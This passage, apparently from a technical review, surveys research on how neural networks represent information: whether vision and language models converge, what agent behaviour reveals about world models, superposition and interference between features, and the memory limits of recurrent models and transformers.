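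To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues measured how well language models align with vision models:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and save a vector for each.
2. For each picture, list the ten other pictures with the closest vectors. For its caption, list the ten closest captions.
3. Count the picture–caption pairs that appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all 1,024.
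4. Repeat for every combination of layers in the two models, and keep the highest score.

For $n$ pairs and lists of length $k$, the score is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_{\text{image}}(i)$ and $N_{\text{text}}(i)$ are the two lists for pair $i$.

The better a language model predicted text, the better it aligned with vision models. But the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average. Two unrelated sets of vectors would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement reduced by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

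"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists several limits to its claim that neural networks' representations are converging. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption can't fully convey an eclipse, so image and text representations can align only as far as the two share information. Networks built for one narrow purpose may never converge. Researchers also tend to design systems that imitate people, which could make networks alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

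### Tests of convergence

Similarity scores can rise even when two models have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Longer vectors inflate some measures by chance, and deeper models offer more combinations of layers from which to pick the highest score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then recomputed the entire score, including the search for the best layers. Many such shuffles show how high the score gets by chance. If $\tau$ is the level that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

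$$\frac{\text{score} - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or zero if this is negative.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all items, near and far. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA alignment fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. With the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall layout or even the distances between neighbours.

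A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that, with the original study's preprocessing, the trend in CKA with model size keeps its direction after calibration, both halfway through the models and at the last layer. It therefore treats global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that CKA and neighbour lists differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

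The nearest-neighbour result has its own weakness, because 1,024 pictures are a sparse collection. The closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption that names the same make.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 pairs but looked for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. The alignment between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, stayed well aligned in equally large collections, so the size of the collection alone can't explain the fall. Alignment between vision and language also stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. The two kinds of model therefore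 largely match on broad categories but not on which members of a category they place closest together.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend had continued. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, alignment levelled off among recent models. The old trend line predicted these models' alignment less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability that are closer to next-word prediction.

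The captions may account for some of this levelling off. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models using several sets of captions. The correlation between alignment and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test.

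Alignment between vision and language models rose above 0.3 on the better captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their result supports a continuing trend in coarse agreement but doesn't address the loss of agreement in large collections.

### What agreement between models can establish

If two robots separately learn to sort the same blocks by shape, their representations can agree perfectly even though both leave out colour. Agreement is evidence that a representation isn't an accident of one network, but it can't rule out an omission that both networks learned from the same data or task.

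The language models that Koepke and colleagues compared could easily share omissions of this kind. Within a category of pictures, six models from different families agreed almost perfectly on which descriptions were most alike, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All six received the same descriptions, so if a description left out which way a car was facing, all six lacked that fact, and comparing them with one another could not have revealed the gap.

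Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence, because photographs and captions usually omit different things. But people choose what to photograph and write about, and much of both kinds of training data comes from the internet. Koepke and colleagues see the agreement on broad categories as an expected result of that overlap. Language models may also grow alike because they approach the same compression bound, which is a property of text rather than of the world. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), warns that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations, and suggests judging representations by what a system can do with them.

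Some of the evidence comes from comparing models with something outside them. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are to one another, once from language models and once from how often colours appear near each other in photographs. Both sets of similarities roughly matched human colour perception. This is good evidence about colour, but little evidence about variables that nobody has checked. When two models give different values for the same fact, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong value. Only a comparison with the known state of the world can show whether a value is right.

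### Agents that reach many goals

A different argument avoids comparisons between models and starts from what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct how its environment works. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
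- The agent observes the state fully and follows a fixed rule that turns a history and a goal into an action.
- A goal can consist of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, with $n$ greater than 1. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Write $P$ for the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and $\hat{P}$ for the estimate reconstructed from the agent's choices. Then

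$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. In a simplified example, each pull of a lever releases a pellet with an unknown probability. The agent must commit to one of two outcomes for the next 100 pulls, either at most 30 pellets or more than 30. A capable agent picks the likelier outcome. Repeating the choice with other thresholds shows where the agent switches, which gives an estimate of the lever's probability. Each new threshold acts as an added task because it helps distinguish possible environments that the earlier thresholds could not tell apart.

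For an event with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 when $n = 101$ and 0.02 when $n = 1{,}001$. But for a rare event with $P = 0.001$, the bound when $n = 101$ is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard even when we can infer almost nothing from its choices about a rare event except that it is rare.

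The result doesn't extend to short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent need not reveal any non-trivial bound on the environment's probabilities. To choose well, the agent may only need to identify which action is more likely to work, and that action is the same whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

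Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This happened even though the agent failed completely at some goals, so the method can work when the agent doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

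The original theorem doesn't cover models trained only to predict text, because its assumption about success rates applies to agents pursuing goals in an environment. The result about short-sighted agents doesn't apply either, because it concerns agents that output an action, while a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities form a predictive model of text, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of the world that model captures. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly one step ahead shows that a model can predict well without learning the expected laws.

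Further training on multi-step tasks, such as repairing software, brings a language model closer to the theorem's agents. But real environments change and much of their state can't be observed, and a good average score on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a low failure rate on every goal the proof needs. Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only that someone could recover a model of the environment from the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with such a model.

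### Same output, different structure

The multi-task argument and the theorem leave open how a network organises what it has learned. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to organise it badly, which they call the Fractured Entangled Representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms where one would do, such as one for counting apples and another for counting bricks. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in an image also changes the trees behind them.

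Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned a colour. Visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked. An algorithm then mutated the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding new parts to them. Nobody had to aim for a particular picture, and one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

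Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in standard layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the same picture. The trained copy's output was effectively identical to the original's. Because the input is only a position, they could also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture, and these pictures differed greatly between the two networks. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden units formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

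They then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense. Because the copy may contain the same features in combinations of units, Kumar and colleagues looked for such combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The contrast between the networks remained.

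Both networks turn positions into the same colours, so the hypothesis is more about how a network organises information than how much it keeps. The skull's history may explain why they organise it differently. Its ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features could build on the symmetry, whereas the trained copy learned the whole picture at once.

The comparison is a weak test of broad training because each network learned only one picture, and that task doesn't reward a network for using one mechanism for both halves of the face. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single network on many skulls, but leave that experiment to future work. The network might develop a unified representation, or only more disconnected pieces.

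Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is less direct. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They point out that GPT-4 might have a unified method for adding, or just more separate methods that cover more cases. Both could produce correct answers, so a test to tell them apart has to examine the network's internal workings.

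Later experiments suggest that gradient descent doesn't always produce a patchwork. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can reach solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with models that process both images and text. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the copy trained by gradient descent, but its parts matched features such as the eyes or mouth less neatly than those of the human-bred network. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took pairs of networks with identical outputs, continued training them on something new, and found that the unified networks retained more of what they had already learned.

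## Interference between features that share dimensions

Even a network that has learned every distinction its tasks require must fit them all into vectors with a limited number of dimensions. A language model's vectors typically have a few thousand dimensions, far fewer than the number of people, places and topics mentioned in the text it processes. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "written in French", that a network represents as a direction. The stronger the property, the further the vector extends in that direction. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

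Directions at right angles don't overlap, but $m$ dimensions have room for only $m$ of them. Beyond that number, anyone who reads one feature also picks up part of the others. In the notation of *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), reading along the direction $f_i$ of feature $i$ gives

$$a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $f_i \cdot f_j$ measures how far two directions overlap. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

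### Why rare features can share a dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied interference in small networks whose features they had defined themselves. Each input $x$ is a list of feature values. A value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then tries to rebuild it:

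$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so $W^{\top}W$ contains the overlaps between all pairs of directions. The biases $b$ are adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction, giving more weight to features the researchers marked as more important.

When most features were active at once, the network gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it kept more and let their directions overlap, which a version without the ReLU never did.

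The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, shows why rarity matters. The network could use its single number for the first feature and always output 0 for the second. Or it could store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the unwanted negative reading and both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, they partly cancel. Write $p = 1 - S$ for the probability that a feature is active. With no bias, the average squared errors are

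$$\text{one feature dropped: } \frac{p}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{both features stored: } \frac{p^2}{3}$$

When two features share a dimension, errors occur only when both are active, whereas dropping one of them causes an error every time that feature is active. If each is independently active 5% of the time, sharing causes errors a twentieth as often as dropping.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variance of two features that share dimensions as the features become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. A linear probe could therefore score an $R^2$ of only 0.5 on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

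### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that a network with two dimensions arranged five equally important features, each active with probability 5%, as a regular pentagon. Suppose the five directions are unit vectors 72 degrees apart. The dot product is $\cos 72° = 0.309$ for neighbours and $\cos 144° = -0.809$ for features two steps apart. A bias of $-0.309$ is just enough to cancel the interference between neighbours.

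If feature 1 is active at full strength, its own reading is $1 - 0.309 = 0.691$. Its neighbours read $0.309 - 0.309 = 0$, and the other two come out negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The network has identified the right feature, though it understates its strength. (Trained networks make up for this by using vectors somewhat longer than 1.)

If features 1 and 3 are active together, the readings are

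$$\text{features 1 and 3: } \text{ReLU}(1 - 0.809 - 0.309) = \text{ReLU}(-0.118) = 0$$

$$\text{feature 2: } \text{ReLU}(0.309 + 0.309 - 0.309) = 0.309$$

Both active features vanish, and the network reports feature 2, which is absent. Neighbours fare much better:

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
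| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better decoder can't fix the error in the last row, because the vector doesn't contain the information about which features are present. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the vector is the same as if feature 2 alone were active at strength 0.618. Making the feature vectors longer doesn't help either, because the sum still points along feature 2. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with three features 120 degrees apart. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and the vector is the same as for an empty input.

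The code nevertheless works well on the data it was trained for. When each feature is active 5% of the time, an input with feature 2 alone is 19 times as common as one with only features 1 and 3. About 1% of inputs contain exactly two features that aren't neighbours. But if each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would contain more than one feature, and the same network would often fail.

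When features share dimensions, the accuracy of the code depends on how often those features occurred together in training. For example, photographs rarely contain both snow and a camel, so a network can give the two features conflicting directions with almost no increase in training error. The network may then detect neither in a photograph of a camel in the snow, even though it recognises each well in other photographs.

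### How training decides which features overlap

Elhage and colleagues also varied how features occurred together. When the network had enough dimensions, it placed features at right angles if they tended to occur together, so that they didn't interfere. With fewer dimensions, it placed them side by side, which is consistent with the pentagon, where neighbours can be active together without harm. With fewer still, it stored only the sum of two such features, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discarded their difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. A later layer could then detect the pair but not separate the contributions of $a$ and $b$. Having too few dimensions can therefore merge states even when the training task rewards keeping them apart.

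Rare features lose space first. When one of the five features in the pentagon became rarer, the others moved towards it. Beyond a certain point, the network stopped representing that feature and arranged the remaining four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

How many features a layer can hold also depends on the decoder. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as $k^2$ for a single linear map to read every combination of up to $k$ active features. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activation vector needs a width only roughly proportional to $k$, if the feature directions are suitable. At widths between these two, the information is present but a linear probe can't reliably extract it.

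Interference also makes a network easier to attack, because slight changes to many features can add up to a large false reading of one. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes a tenth the size of an average input and found that the toy networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In a replication, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

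The link between superposition and vulnerability to attack is less consistent outside this setting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that training on attacked inputs reduced the number of features when the task was demanding for the network's size, but allowed it to grow when the task was simple. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, such training should always reduce superposition.

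### Generalisation and identification

Overlap can also be useful. If a network's directions for red and orange overlap because the colours look alike, the network can apply what it has learned about red to orange, though the overlap also makes the two colours harder to tell apart. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that overlaps in language models may similarly reflect similarities in meaning.

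In *Bound by Semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) measure this trade-off with two tasks. In the generalisation task, a model sees two items and a query, and must pick the item closer to the query. In the identification task, the query is a copy of one of the items, and the model must identify which one.

They assume two items count as similar if the distance between them is below a fixed cutoff, and completely dissimilar otherwise. Given two items, the model picks whichever counts as similar to the query. If both do, or neither does, it guesses. Let $b$ be the average share of the space that counts as similar to a given point, weighted by how often items come from each part.

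In the generalisation task, exactly one of the two items is similar to the query with probability $2b(1-b)$. That item is always the closer one, so the model is right. In all other cases it is right half the time, which gives

$$\text{generalisation} = \tfrac{1}{2} + b - b^2$$

In the identification task, the copy always counts as similar. The model has to guess only if the other item does too, which happens with probability $b$:

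$$\text{identification} = 1 - \tfrac{b}{2}$$

With $b = 0.1$, the model generalises correctly 59% of the time and identifies correctly 95% of the time. With $b = 0.5$, both figures are 75%, and 75% is the best generalisation the cutoff allows. Raising $b$ further makes both tasks harder.

More items make the problem much worse. For $n$ items, the probability of identifying the right one is

$$\frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb}$$

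which falls roughly as $1/n$ when $n$ is large. Their formulas give the following results:

| Share counted as similar ($b$) | Number of items | Generalisation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Broad similarity was best for generalising between two items, but with eight it is worse at both tasks. A network tuned to compare things in pairs could therefore do badly in a crowded scene. Nurisso and colleagues propose that this explains why vision–language models, which process both images and text, have trouble with several objects at once.

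Nurisso and colleagues call the curve that links the two scores universal, because it doesn't depend on what the items are or how they are distributed. This holds only under several assumptions:

- Similarity is all or nothing, depends only on distance, and contains no noise.
- The model chooses in proportion to similarity, and the items are independent random draws.
- The space is homogeneous, so every point has the same share of similar items. Otherwise generalisation falls by the variance of that share.

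The conflict comes from the cutoff. If similarity fell off steeply with distance but the model could still compare very small similarities exactly, it could do both tasks almost perfectly. In simulations with up to eight dimensions and a gradual fall in similarity, adding dimensions improved identification at about the same level of generalisation. The theory does not cover representations that combine simpler parts, which is how language models are often thought to represent facts.

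### Testing the trade-off in networks

Nurisso and colleagues first trained a version of the toy model without biases on 50 items in ten dimensions, repeating each experiment ten times. Networks that only had to reconstruct their input became steadily better at identification but no better at generalisation. Networks that learned to judge which items were closest on a circle improved at both tasks until they reached the boundary the theory predicts. After that, identification kept improving while generalisation declined.

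The networks hadn't learned an all-or-nothing cutoff, so the simple formulas matched their scores only roughly. Similarity instead fell off in a straight line with distance. For that case, the researchers derived

$$\text{generalisation} = \tfrac{1}{2} + b - 0.81\,b^2, \qquad \text{identification} = 1 - 0.31\,b$$

which fitted well. The shape of the trade-off is thus more general than the particular numbers in the table.

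They also fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on bird photographs. One part of the training objective rewarded it for naming the right species, and another for judging which of two species was more closely related to a third. As they gave more weight to the second part, the network became better at judging relatedness and worse at identifying species. This is direct evidence of a trade-off in a realistic network, although any two objectives competing for the same parameters might produce one.

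The experiments with larger models tested only for a cutoff. Three language models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters answered questions about which of two people was born closer to a given year. Their accuracy fell as that year got further from the two birth years, consistent with a cutoff of about 70 to 80 years. Two vision–language models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, had to identify which of four shapes in the corners of an image was nearest to a red cross. They also became less accurate beyond a distance that differed between the models.

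The birth years may have another explanation. If two people were born in 1580 and 1620 and the question is about 1900, the distances are 320 and 280 years. These differ by only an eighth, so the question would be hard for a model that compared distances by their ratio, even without a cutoff. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the trade-off itself in large language or vision–language models.

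### Measuring interference in language models

A language model's final layer has one direction for each token in its vocabulary, which usually means more than 50,000 directions in a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated these tokens as features and measured their overlaps in four families of open models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, so a typical overlap in a model with 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016.

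This average is close to the smallest possible when vectors greatly outnumber dimensions. Random directions would give the same average, so it doesn't show that training arranged the tokens carefully. The stronger evidence comes from prediction errors. The theory predicts that the part of the loss due to model size shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, and the best fit to the models' losses was $1/m^{0.91}$, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

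If overlap causes this part of the loss, doubling a model's width nearly halves that part. But wider models usually also have more layers, and Shi and colleagues expect processing in those layers to contribute a similar amount to the loss. They think the fits support the connection, but that the mechanism is still to be established.

An average loss also can't identify which facts a model will get wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict this from the angles between concepts. They used questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*:

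1. Keep only the questions for which the model can answer each part separately, here "Who wrote *1984*?" and "When was George Orwell born?"
2. Save the model's vector at the last token of each part.
3. Subtract the average vector for questions of the same general type, because these averages would otherwise dominate the angles.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A larger absolute value means more overlap.
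5. Ask the combined question, and check whether the model is wrong more often when the overlap is large.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855, and the relationship was similarly strong in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The −0.855 figure compares averages over groups of questions. Averaging smooths out much of the variation, so interference predicts accuracy on a single question less well than the figure suggests.

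The same approach worked for facts in other languages. Lu and colleagues compared a model's vector for an English question with the directions that varied most in text from another language. The model was more likely to get the translated question wrong when the overlap was larger. Across three models, the overlap predicted errors better than a simple baseline for every language except Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that Qwen's bilingual training may let it represent facts directly in Chinese, without combining them with a separate representation of the language.

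These results show that overlap predicts errors, but not that it causes them. Two concepts with similar vectors may be hard to combine for some other reason, such as a shortage of training examples that involve both. Lu and colleagues ruled out several such explanations in small networks they trained on artificial commands. They didn't change the angle between two concepts' vectors in a large model to test whether this changed its answers.

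Large models may also correct some interference before it does harm. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measured how language models respond to small disturbances in different directions. On a scale where 2 means the model treats no direction specially, directions found by contrasting inputs scored about 2.3, while random directions did not exceed 2. This result is consistent with later layers suppressing weak, accidental readings and preserving strong ones. The paper can't confirm that explanation because nobody knows the true feature directions in these models.

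*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by adding a penalty that pushes a language model's features towards right angles. On data about animals, the strongest penalty raised a text-overlap score of the model's behaviour from 0.761 to 0.819, more than the margin of error. On data about locations, the score barely changed, from 0.898 to 0.894. Reducing overlap between features can therefore improve behaviour, but two small datasets aren't enough to show how many of a language model's ordinary mistakes are due to interference.

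## Errors that build up over many steps

Some systems carry a vector from one step to the next, so any interference or missing detail in it carries over too. Recurrent networks, including recent state-space models such as Mamba, process text this way, updating a list of numbers called the state after every token. Learned simulators also work step by step, for example by predicting a robot's next position from their own previous prediction. A recurrent network's state can run out of room as a text gets longer, and a simulator's small errors can grow with every prediction.

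### How many histories a state can distinguish

A transformer stores vectors for every earlier token and uses a mechanism called attention to read from them, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent network's state stays the same size, so long texts take less compute to process. But a state of $b$ bits has only $2^b$ possible values. If there are more possible histories than that, at least two must lead to the same state, and the network can't distinguish them from then on.

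Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this argument into a limit on copying. Suppose a network reads $n$ random symbols from an alphabet of $D$ and then has to reproduce them. Everything it writes depends on its state at the end of the input, so it can produce at most $2^b$ different strings, while $D^n$ strings are equally likely. Therefore

$$P(\text{perfect copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^n}$$

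A state of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits. A symbol from an alphabet of 32 takes 5 bits, so the state can hold at most 3,276 symbols. Perfect copying becomes almost impossible just beyond that length. For example, a string of 3,280 symbols takes 16,400 bits, 16 more than the state can hold, so the chance of a perfect copy is at most $2^{-16}$, or one in 65,536.

Extra parameters or computation can't raise this limit. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to newer designs such as Mamba-3 and DeltaNet. However, the calculation assumes random symbols. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so it takes fewer bits to store, and many tasks need only a summary of it.

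### Learning to copy

Having enough room doesn't guarantee that a network learns to use it. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba and an LSTM (an older recurrent network) to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, until all of them copied the strings perfectly. They then tested the networks on strings of up to 1,000 tokens and counted a copy as correct only if every token matched. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than 50 tokens. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, and one with a position encoding designed for copying was nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens.

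The early failures apparently happened because the recurrent networks had learned a method of copying that worked only at the lengths they were trained on. Lack of capacity can't explain them, since sixty random letters take about 282 bits, which would fit in nine 32-bit numbers.

Recurrent networks did much better when they received the search target before the string. In one task, a network had to find a given short sequence in a string and output what followed it. When the short sequence came after the string, recurrent networks did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they only had to detect that sequence and could discard the rest, and they handled longer strings perfectly.

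Jelassi and colleagues also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size, so a model can have a good average prediction loss and still be seriously weak at recall.

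### What newer recurrent designs have changed

Many newer recurrent models use linear attention, in which the state is a matrix $M$. For each token, the network computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ and adds their product to the matrix. It then looks something up with a query $q$:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad M_t^{\top} q = \sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

If $q$ matches one key, the result is that key's value plus a share of every other value whose key overlaps with $q$. The same interference arises when features share dimensions. Newer designs limit it by removing old content. Some shrink the whole matrix a little at each step, while DeltaNet subtracts some of what the matrix already returns for a key before storing a new value under it.

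Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single layers of several such designs to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The layers reproduced about one token for every 30 numbers in the state. Each token carries 12 bits, and 30 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 480, so the layers used about a fortieth of their nominal capacity. On a related pair-recall task, accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as expected from interference.

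Even at that ratio, current states are large enough to hold long passages. The models in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) have states of 262,144 numbers per layer, which would hold nearly 9,000 tokens.

Models trained in the ordinary way use this capacity poorly. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a DeltaNet language model and a comparable transformer, each with about 340 million parameters, and showed each model a 2,048-token passage twice in a row. The second time, DeltaNet predicted 56% of tokens correctly and the transformer 95.4%. With 4,096-token passages, DeltaNet got about 50%, roughly what it could guess from the wording without having seen the passage before.

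After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet reached 99.8% accuracy at 4,096 tokens with no increase in state size. The fine-tuning also damaged its general ability. Its accuracy on text that hadn't appeared in the prompt fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto had more success with a milder treatment. They repeated some sentences within the training text and gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a longer context. Across four designs, this closed the gap with a normally trained transformer in predicting rare word pairs that had appeared far back in the text, but it made general prediction slightly worse. Only 1.7% of tokens in their ordinary text completed a rare pair seen earlier, so normal training does little to encourage long-range recall.

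Some recent models combine attention with a recurrent state. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They let each model read a context, then erased either its attention memory or its recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items when they had only the attention memory, but scored zero with only the recurrent state, even on short lists. The recurrent state mainly carried the style of the answer, such as which language to use. It also kept the gist of a list. After reading "bed", "rest" and "pillow", models with only this state tended to answer, wrongly, that "sleep" had also been on the list.

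These results show what each memory contributes to the answer, but the recurrent state may still contain the exact items in a form the model doesn't use. Afendulev and colleagues left for future work the probing experiments that could test this.

A model can also store details outside the network. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) proved in *To Infinity and Beyond* that a model with fixed memory must eventually fail at tasks whose range of possible answers keeps growing, even if it writes out its reasoning. They also trained Mamba to add numbers of up to five digits using an external memory that it could consult repeatedly, and it could then add 1,000-digit numbers.

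### Long prompts at limited precision

A transformer avoids the fixed-size state, but it still predicts the next token from a single vector, the one at the last position. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that this vector can become almost identical for different prompts. Their theorem covers a sequence and a copy with one extra repeat of the last token. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two final vectors get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows.

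This happens because attention takes a weighted average over the tokens, and a single token affects that average less as the number of tokens grows. Suppose a layer gives equal weight to $n$ digits, all of them 1 except for a single 0. The average is $1 - 1/n$. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. Once $n$ exceeds 512, the average rounds to 1, the same value as for a string of all 1s. The injectivity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes exact arithmetic.

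Real networks can give some tokens far more weight than others, so the length at which this happens varies. Barbero and colleagues measured the vectors that Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, produced for strings of ones that differed by a single digit. The difference between the vectors was close to the limit of the number format at a length of only about 50. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied.

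They also asked Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a 0. When the string reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did better when the 0 came first. This fits their analysis, because every later position can draw on the first token and pass its information along, while the last token has far fewer routes to the output. When the task was to copy a string of ones, putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

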